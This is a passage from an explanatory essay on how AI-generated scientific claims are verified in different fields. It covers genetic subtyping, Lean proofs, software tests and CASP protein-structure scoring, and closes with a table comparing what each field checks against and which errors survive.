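Claims that a disease has several genetic subtypes are partly testable. An AI can sort patients into groups by their DNA, and researchers often judge the grouping with the silhouette index, which is high when patients resemble their own group much more than the next nearest one. As Miller and colleagues point out, the index can't detect when the groups reflect ancestry or sex instead of the disease. A trial could test whether the groups respond differently to a drug, which is usually what doctors want subtypes to predict, but different responses wouldn't prove that the groups are separate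 diseases.

Researchers can't run a randomised trial of a migration that happened 5,000 years ago, so studies of ancestry and evolutionary history have to rely on surviving evidence such as ancient DNA.

### Proofs, software and protein structures

Mathematics has the strongest check. When someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Because the kernel checks the whole proof rather than a sample of cases, there is no margin of error, and it doesn't matter how an AI found the proof.

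People can still mistranslate the theorem into Lean. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the formula a − b + b = a is false whenever b is larger than a. Someone who forgets this convention could write a valid proof of a different theorem from the one they intended.

Software tests are quick too, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. A programmer can check that a program turns ACCG into CGGT, the sequence of the opposite strand. The program could pass a thousand such tests and still crash on the letter N, which sequencing files use for an unknown base. It could also pass every test and give wrong results because the team supplied the wrong reference genome. Tests check whether a program does what its programmers specified, and the specification itself may be wrong.

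The closest parallel to a sealed genomic prediction is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams receive only each protein's sequence and predict its shape. The CAGI challenges use the same idea for genetic variants.

CASP's main score averages the percentages of a protein's building blocks that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If those percentages are 60, 80, 94 and 98, the score is 83. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92, far ahead of the other teams. The result was convincing because the team couldn't have fitted its model to the answers, and because laboratories can measure the shape of most of these proteins very precisely. But the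 contest depends on proteins whose shapes laboratories can measure, so a good score is weaker evidence about proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape.

Fast checks also let developers correct an AI more often. A developer can check millions of attempted proofs in the time the Swedish trial took to produce one comparison.

| Field | What the answer is checked against | When it arrives | Error that can survive |
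|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Axioms and rules of logic | Usually seconds to hours | The formal theorem differs from the intended one |
| Software | Tests that people or AI wrote | Usually seconds to hours | Untested inputs, or the wrong requirements |
| Protein structure in CASP | Unpublished laboratory structures | Months | Poor predictions for proteins that laboratories can't solve |
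| Cancer screening | Biopsies and later diagnoses | Years | Overdiagnosis |
| Treatment guided by DNA | Patients' outcomes in a randomised trial | Months to years | Later patients differ from those in the trial |
| Variant calling | A few well-studied genomes | At once | Mistakes in regions without reliable labels |
| Variant effects in cells | New experiments | Weeks to months | Effects that occur only in a living body |
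| Cause of one person's disease | Family data, experiments and similar cases | Sometimes never | A coincidental variant gets the blame |
| Ancestry and evolutionary history | Ancient DNA, where it exists | Sometimes never | A wrong assumption that all the models share |
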